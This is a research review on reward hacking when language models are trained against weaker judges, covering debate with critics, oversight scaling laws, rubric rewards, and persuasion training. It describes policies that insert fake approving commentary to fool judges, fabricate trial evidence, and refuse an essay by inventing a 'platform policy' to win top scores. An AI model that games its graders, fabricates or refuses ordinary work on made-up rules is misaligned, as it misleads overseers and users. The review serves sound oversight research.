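Researchers disagree about what makes training against a weaker judge dangerous. Some think the damage grows with the capability gap between the policy and the judge, because a more capable policy can make mistakes the judge can't recognize. Others think it depends on how well the judge grades, whether or not the policy is more capable. If the second view is right, developers can fix the problem permanently with a better judge, but if the first is right, the problem returns with every improvement in the policy.

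### A policy that overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues designed their experiment around this situation. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when it attempted them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training, while the judge never changed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, so both models had room to improve. These were the policy's best results on problems it hadn't trained on:

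| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic's objections (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training on the judge's verdicts alone raised the policy's accuracy to about six points above the judge's own, which is more than half of the improvement that the answer key produced. So a judge can train a model to outperform it, at least when the model has unused ability.

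Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether an answer was correct. The paper plots the fall but doesn't state its size.

The policy began adding commentary to its solutions that approved each step, written as if by the judge or an opposing critic. About 90% of solutions included such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also wrote with unearned authority, relied on shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the policy's steps.

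In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type it after some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The policy then praised its own solution in the critic's name, although this run had no critic, and added "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge accepted the answer and called the reasoning sound, even though its own evaluation put letter 9 last and the solution had put it first.

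These tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the policy trained on the answer key, it earned much higher reward on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when it trained on the judge, and the contrast was sharper with only a fifth of the training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while the mathematics needed differs from question to question. If so, a policy could learn to fool a judge on a few problems and then fool it on all the others.

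Two simple remedies made things worse. In one, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem. The policy learned to exploit this faster than it had learned to exploit verdicts on single solutions, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the policy had to write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. The first result counts against the idea that seeing two answers side by side protects a judge, an idea supported by earlier studies that did not use this kind of training.

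### Models told to answer wrongly

The best evidence for optimism in the same paper is a sabotage test in which Kenton and colleagues told the policy to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the policy followed the instruction, though sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, the policy stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs.

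Nobody had rewarded the model for being correct, but its correct solutions won more of the judge's votes than the wrong ones it could write. This happened both with the judge alone and with a critic, so it supports the general claim that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

Without a critic, however, the protection was temporary. When the researchers repeated the test with a weaker version of the judge, accuracy rose as the policy abandoned the sabotage instruction, then fell as it learned to fool the judge. Training for reward caused both changes. An instruction in a prompt is fairly easy to train away, and the researchers call this a mild test. A model that had learned to mislead people during earlier training might not lose the habit so quickly.

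### The gap or the judge?

The weaker judge was the same Flash Lite model with its private reasoning switched off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems. The policy learned to exploit it much faster. But the change both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap in ability between judge and policy, so the result can't show which mattered. The Python experiment by Plesner and colleagues, in which a judge half the policy's size did worse than a much larger one, has the same limitation. People often have this kind of evidence in mind when they say that judge rewards fail once the policy is more capable than the judge.

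Wang tried to separate the two explanations by pairing each of two policies with judges of different sizes. If the gap between judge and policy matters, a policy should take longer to fool a judge that is further ahead of it. If the judge's own quality matters, a better judge should take longer to fool, even when the policy is stronger.

The measure of judge quality was the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which statisticians call the AUC. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. To measure the damage, Wang calculated how much of the judge's remaining room for error the policy had used up:

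fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate)

This measure is 0% if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 100% if it accepts all of them.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance, each between two pairings of a judge with a policy. In each, the judge has a larger lead over the policy in the first pairing, but the second pairing has the better judge. The lead is the judge's AUC compared with the policy's accuracy on a logarithmic scale. All the judges below are Qwen2.5 models.

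| Policy and judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 81.6% |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 41.4% |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 97.5% |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 65.4% |

Both comparisons went against the gap explanation. The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge about three and a half times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge, although the 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy.

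Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the final depth of the damage was −0.69, so better judges tended to be fooled less. The correlation between the judge's lead and the depth of the damage was −0.30, which could easily be zero with so few pairings. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon the exploitation began.

A judge's size was a good guide to how well it held up only within a family of models. In each of the three families Wang tested, the larger judge did better. But among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the same small policy fooled Qwen 37% of the time, Llama 67% and OLMo 85%.

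Wang hardly tested judges much weaker than the policy, so the results don't settle what happens in that case. Eleven of the 12 pairings used a judge at least as large as the policy. The exception paired the 1.5B policy with a 0.6B judge from the newer Qwen3 family, but the two were almost equally able: the judge solved 58.5% of the test problems and the policy solved 61%. The fooled fraction was 98.0% with this judge, but it was already 96.5% with the 1.5B judge used for comparison, so a smaller judge could not have done noticeably worse.

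The statistics can't fully separate the explanations either. For any one policy, Wang's measure of the lead is the judge's AUC, rescaled, minus a constant, so the two measures rank the judges identically. Only the difference between the two policies can separate the explanations, and both policies were weak.

The two explanations may also conflict less than they seem to. Four of Wang's judges graded both policies before any training, and all four were less accurate on the stronger policy's answers. The 1.5B judge's AUC, for example, was 0.740 on the 0.5B policy's answers and 0.677 on the 1.5B policy's. Gupta and Joshi report a much larger effect from the research they survey, where the share of wrong answers that a reference-free judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. A judge's quality therefore depends partly on the policy it grades. Its accuracy on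 the policy's current answers may matter most, and a widening capability gap between judge and policy is one thing that lowers that accuracy.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to combine ability and task in one model. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to get something past it, and give each side an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

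1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a 400-point disadvantage it is about 9%.

The ratings measure skill at one particular game, which depends on general ability but isn't the same as it. In the mathematical model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the player has mastered the game. The slope can differ between the overseer and the player hiding flaws, so oversight can get harder even when both have the same general ability. In an invented example, an extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at hiding flaws but only half a point at finding them. If the two players start equal in both ability and skill, and each gains 400 points of general ability, the overseer ends up 200 points behind in the game and its chance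 of winning falls from 50% to 24%.

Engels and colleagues estimated these slopes by having language models play four games and using Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability. They then calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a final opponent 400 points stronger, with a chain of intermediate overseers where that helped.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
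|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, 51.7%, but a judge that picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so this is close to no oversight. In the other games, an overseer that acts at random almost never wins.

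How the results change with model capability is more informative than these estimates. On factual questions, stronger judges picked the right side more often, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. When the task was to plant flaws in code, the opponent's skill rose faster than the overseer's. More able models were more likely to plant a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

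All the opponents in these games followed instructions to deceive, and none had trained against its overseer. The model therefore describes the overseer's chances before such training starts, and Wang's and Kenton's results suggest that training would lower them. Chatbot Arena ratings are also an awkward measure for this subject, because they are based on which answers people prefer.

### Giving the judge a critic

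If a weak judge can't find the flaws in a solution, a stronger model might be able to point them out. Kenton and colleagues based their debate runs on this idea. One model acted as both solver and critic, writing a solution and then, under a different prompt, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. Developers would use only the solution after training, and the critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

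In the debate runs, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with the judge alone, which closed 45% of the gap to training on the answer key. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but cautions that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The stability is more valuable than the higher peak because it makes stopping training at the right moment less important.

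Accuracy may have stayed stable partly because the policy had not yet learned to fool the judge. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game steady, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to learn this at each step. However, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed there, and by then neither side was still improving consistently against earlier versions of the other. A longer run would show more clearly whether accuracy holds.

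The critic's behavior was less reassuring. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it almost never conceded, because conceding earned no reward. It did point out skipped steps and real errors, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Kenton and colleagues describe in their blog post critiques that used bold type and capital letters heavily to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

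A word limit on critiques curbed the critic's gaming of the judge. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed, as expected when nearly every solution loses. The researchers then penalized critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits worked. They think that without some such restriction, the critic will game the judge by default. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

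The critic also had to train alongside the solver. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't train, results were similar to or worse than those with the judge alone.

With the weakened judge, the critic helped less and behaved worse. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a third turn for the solver to answer the critique made the judge's verdicts more stable and raised accuracy almost to that of the full-strength judge with a critic. The extra turn made no difference for the full-strength judge, whose accuracy was already holding up.

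Debate can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, but the quality of the arguments doesn't explain why. The solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its reply. When the researchers told the critic, as well as the solver, to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse. The solver's accuracy still rose about as much. Perhaps false accusations against both right and wrong solutions act more like noise than like a bias the solver can exploit.

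### When a weak judge can use a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They didn't train any models. A stronger model wrote a solution, a second copy of it served as the critic, and a weaker model from the same company judged the result. The critic could either agree or object, so it acted more like a second reviewer than an opponent.

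The table uses macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect score is 1. The scores come from the researchers' follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Judge's score from the solution only | Judge's score with debate |
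|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The judge's false-positive rate was 7 to 10 points lower than when the stronger model argued for its own solution unopposed.

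Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the pairings that improved, judges checked the solution themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed debates that ended in a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of such cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had begun to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

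The follow-up describes this as a "capabilities threshold", above which a judge can benefit from debate. The threshold depends on more than the judge's ability to solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight and gained the most, while the gpt-oss judge solved 59% of its programming problems and gained nothing. The two pairings with the widest gaps in the table also improved. However, the tasks differ. A judge can quickly check a proposed rule for a logic puzzle against the puzzle's worked examples, but it has no such quick test for a program. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general pattern.

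The threshold looks less certain in mathematics. The follow-up counts the gpt-oss pairing as a success there because the judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 when the solver argued unopposed. But the same judge also scored 0.75 when it read the solution alone, so debate only undid the harm of the one-sided argument. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate raised the larger Qwen judge's score by about five points and lowered the smallest judge's by five.

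Even the judges that improved may have done little checking. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics err more often on hard problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping". Deferring to the critic is harmless while the critic is honest and able. But in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the reward trained the critic to object to everything, and a judge that defers to such a critic would reject correct solutions too. The findings on replies to the critic also differ. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no difference to the verdict, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped the weakened judge during training.

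### Correct answers that fail to convince

A weak judge can also reject correct answers. In the research on reference-free judges that Gupta and Joshi survey, a judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest quarter. The policy has the most to learn from the hard problems, and a more capable policy would first surpass its judge on them.

Rejecting correct answers may only slow training, or it may contribute to pushing the policy in the wrong direction, depending on how often the judge accepts wrong answers to the same problems. Suppose a judge accepts 51% of correct answers to hard problems and catches only 17% of wrong ones, accepting the other 83%. Its *J* on those problems is 0.51 − 0.83 = −0.32, so training on them would push the policy away from correct answers. Both figures appear in the research that Gupta and Joshi survey, but they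 come from different breakdowns of the data, so combining them gives a worst case, not a measurement.

Other judges make the opposite error when a problem is too hard for them and accept wrong answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems rejected few correct ones but caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Its rejections were nearly always right. The paper therefore proposes trusting rejections as counterexamples and treating an acceptance as showing only that the judge found no fault. Before using this approach, a developer would need to know whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, since an overly strict judge would train the model to avoid correct answers.

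Some rejections result from the developer's own precautions. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to fail any solution that cited an advanced theorem without proving it, because the policy might invent theorems. The rule makes sense for a judge that can't look anything up, but it also fails correct solutions that cite real theorems without proof. Commit-first judging would also reject more correct solutions here than it did on Zhou's easy problems, because this judge's own initial answer would be wrong about a third of the time.

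Better arguments don't necessarily fix this. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic. It learned with reasonable accuracy to state whether a solution was correct when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Evidently it could learn to recognize correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge to accept the right answer. The researchers suggest that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its first impression, or responded too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Either problem would limit how much debate can help a weak judge, since debate relies on the judge changing its mind for good reasons.

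Human experts can also be weaker than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a specialist's solution. The researchers graded AI agents by comparing their final numbers with the specialists' answers rather than using a language-model judge, which would add its own errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer was correct in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

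These errors were in an answer key, not a judge's verdicts, and nobody was training a model on them. But a model trained on that key would have lost reward for correct answers wherever the key was wrong, and a judge with the specialists' misconceptions would have had the same effect. The check covered only answers that differed from the key, so it would have missed any error that the model and a specialist shared.

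The correct answers were eventually accepted because the specialists could redo their calculations and had a reason to. An ordinary training run has no step for rechecking. When the judge rejects a correct answer, the algorithm makes that answer less likely and moves on to the next problem.

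## Medicine, science and writing: where no answer key exists

The specialists could settle the disputed physics problems because each had a numerical answer, but a question about tiredness in pregnancy has no such answer to check against. A good response has to be accurate, cover what matters, leave out what doesn't and say when to see a doctor, and two good responses may have few sentences in common. Developers often train models on such questions by having a judge score responses against a rubric. A model can then earn undeserved reward because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric rewards the wrong things.

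### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these two kinds of error. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They calculate the reward as

(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

The result lies between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to an invented rubric for a question about anemia in pregnancy, with criteria similar to those in the study.

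| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that blood plasma increases more than red cells do | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists at least three symptoms | 3 | Not met (lists two) | Met |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | Met | Met |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The long answer gets the higher reward despite its false claim, so training would push the policy toward answers like it. The judge marked every criterion correctly, but the rubric gives more weight to a missing symptom than to a false statement. A careless judge could also miscount the short answer's two symptoms as three, which would raise that answer's reward to 1.

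Rubrics for writing often use a scale instead of a yes-or-no mark. In *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, a frontier model scores each story on several qualities and cites evidence from the text. Some qualities count against the story, including predictable plots, which the researchers identified by comparing stories written by models and people.

### Estimating quality without an answer key

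To look for mistakes by the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics to the same answers. To look for faults in the rubrics, they had the panel compare answers without a rubric. They also checked the judges against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field.

The panel members agreed with the experts about as well as human experts agree with one another, with macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80 in both. The weak judge was only four or five points behind on a fixed set of answers.

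The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the panel isn't necessarily right when it rejects something the strong judge credited. Agreement among three models from different companies is still some evidence that the panel is right. The answers the experts marked came from older GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't show how well any of these judges grade answers from a model trained to get high scores from one of them.

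*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger judge as its standard, points out that a fixed bias would only shift a judge's whole score curve up or down, so it can't explain why one judge's score falls while another's rises. Diverging scores are therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong. Scores that rise together are weaker evidence that the answers are improving, because the model may have found a weakness that both judges share.

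### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

For each judge, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

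| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the policy had just learned to get credit for was missing from its answers, according to the panel. Larger policies didn't help. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share the panel rejected in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

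Part of the rise may come from how the measure works. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few genuine new credits, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But there was also a decline after step 200 on a separate test, HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts. The original model scored 0.21. Training with the weak judge raised this to 0.29 by step 200, but it then slipped to 0.28 while the score from the weak judge kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.32.

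Even the weak judge produced a real improvement, about three-fifths as large as the strong judge's. The weak judge's score did not show when the improvement had ended, but a measure based on the policy's own probabilities did.

The judges made fairly ordinary mistakes. Of about 53,000 criteria they wrongly credited, the most common mistake, at 33%, was giving credit when the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, and in 18% the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same, which suggests that a better judge has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. However, GPT-5.4 described every mistake and a smaller model sorted them, which may have made the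 two judges look more alike than they were.

A policy can also assert that it has done what the rubric asks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges can give high scores to answers that claim to be correct, and that scores fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions not to reward such claims alone. The original judge often gave full marks to every answer to a prompt, so the rubric score could not be used to tell good answers from bad ones. The proposed remedy requires the judge to quote supporting text before crediting a criterion about content.

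### When the rubric favors the worse answer

A strong judge reduces these mistakes, but it still applies whatever rubric it is given. After the strong-judge run in medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, both on the study's own prompts and on HealthBench's:

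| Quality | Study's prompts, before and after training | HealthBench prompts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Across nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but can't list every way an answer might mislead.

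After training, the policy accordingly met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and the share of safety disclaimers it supplied rose from 26% to 60%. Its success at avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew to nearly three times their original length.

The fall in factual correctness partly reflects that extra length. The rating depends on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer can score worse without being less reliable sentence by sentence. During training, higher scores on the inclusion criteria were associated with more false claims but not with a larger share of false claims. The policy therefore wasn't necessarily getting worse at medicine, though the extra false claims could still harm a patient who acts on them.

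The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they were told to count false claims and mark down padding. The comparison is therefore partly between a standard that favors coverage and one that favors accuracy and brevity. Nobody asked doctors which answer they would rather give a patient. The trained model scored higher than the original on the physician-written HealthBench rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. On those prompts, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model in only 57% of the cases where both versions of the panel had a preference.

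A stronger judge reduced this problem too. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts.

These results come from small policies with one run per setting, and they rely on model judges as the main standard. The explanation about rubric weight is untested because nobody repeated the training with a rebalanced rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a related approach and repairs defects in rubrics before training.

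### Writing that also fools the stronger judge

A stronger judge can't measure quality if the policy learns to fool it too, as happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The study treated the scores of one capable model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. It used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which scored answers immediately while others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies to answer general requests.

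The trained models learned to exploit judges that scored immediately, at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training judge's scores climbed toward the maximum of 9 while the scores given by gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Neither a penalty for moving away from the starting model nor a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Benchmark accuracy would not have predicted this, since the 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

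The researchers read the answers and found that this apparent success was misleading. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused, saying that "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then wrote a false marker for the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned essays, word counts and advice about habits. Gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

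The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to get a high score, and adding rules against this specific strategy didn't help.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. On difficult technical prompts it scored 39.1%, but against a different baseline, o3-mini, which is one reason the lower score doesn't prove that technical subjects are safer. The score was also suspiciously high for such a small model, given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.4%.

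A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if they came from the user.

Only Llama policies reached these levels. Two Qwen policies trained with the same scoring judges did not, so the outcome depends on more than the judge. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and may have acquired its weaknesses as well as its standards. Reasoning judges trained without that imitation failed in the usual way. The scores they gave rose during training, but gpt-oss-120b's scores did not.

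Wang and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect in their experiment with planted biases. A model rewarded for praising itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while a model trained the same way without that reward scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above the other model's 8.5.

Writing doesn't always go this badly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training as new faults appear. In creative writing, it had added penalties by step 10 for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and by step 15 for fragments of garbled text. At step 85 it added one for stories that turn something like toothpaste or bridge engineering into an allegory with an emotional lesson. Any reader would notice the garbled text, but some might enjoy the allegory, so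 "correct" is hard to define for fiction.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to comment on people's stories. The reward didn't check whether the comments were accurate, but in a manual evaluation only 2.8% of them received the lowest of five quality ratings and 4.7% the second lowest.

### Rewarding persuasion and nothing else

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed truth from the reward. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The policy played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a skeptical juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the policy's reward was the rise in that probability over three rounds of argument.

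After 100 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model raised the juror's belief from 10% to about 96% on average, a gain of 86 points compared with 49 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the number of different misaligned tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. In the trial of two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, the model cited a handwritten note and a "public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

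The juror had little chance of catching any of this, because it couldn't see the list of evidence and was told that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The prosecutor also had to argue for guilt in every case, whereas a model in ordinary training can earn its reward by being right. The experiment is best read as an extreme case, in which the judge can check nothing and honesty isn't itself rewarded. Even so, some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief.

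Training made the policies worse at recognizing their own fabrications, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. But when Wei and colleagues taught the policies to identify fabrications almost perfectly, they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalizing such tactics directly worked better. Combined with examples of honest persuasion from GPT-5.4-mini, the penalty reduced misaligned tactics by 72% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and 61% for an 8-billion-parameter policy, though both became less persuasive than policies trained without the penalty.

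The same model played the juror and labeled the tactics. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its labels in a sample of 30 trials, but the sample covered only untrained models and models trained with the penalty, not the models that fabricated most.

### An optimizer that deleted the rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system meant to improve a judge of code quality. The judge rated software from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote its instructions, keeping whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One new version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, the system silently filled in a 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92. The system adopted this version as an improvement, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

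A software fault caused that failure, but the judge's ordinary mistakes were also serious. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released its memory and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the same program 1. The judge also praised another program's error handling as defensive when the code was silently discarding every error. Its scores originally matched the reference ratings exactly 46% of the time, and four rounds of rewriting the rubric didn't improve on that. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised exact agreement to 52%.

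The clearest gap between convincing and correct answers came from Wahi's systems for legal compliance review. An optimizer found that the judge favored certain terms, so it added them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding problems in contracts.

These observations come from one company's systems, using one family of models and mostly test sets of fewer than 20 cases. A model, not an engineer, supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code collections. Wahi acknowledges that this is the same arrangement the paper warns against.

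### Which tasks are worst

The fields below are ordered from the largest gap between how convincing and how correct answers are to the smallest. This order rests partly on judgment, because no study has trained the same policy against the same judge in all these fields, and the measures differ.

| Kind of task | Main evidence | How firm the placing is |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided persuasion with hidden evidence | Belief in guilt reached about 96%, with more than six fabrications per trial | Firm for this set-up, but honesty earned nothing |
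| Open-ended requests and creative writing | Unjustified refusals earned top marks and won about 90% of comparisons | Weak: only one of three base models got this far, and other writing studies found milder faults |
| Explanations in medicine and science | The panel rejected 65–75% of new credit late in training with a weak judge, and 15–28% with a strong one | Fairly firm for weak judges, uncertain for strong ones |
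| Mathematics, with a judge that can't see the answer | Acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell | Firm that the two separate, because answer keys exist, but the size varies greatly |
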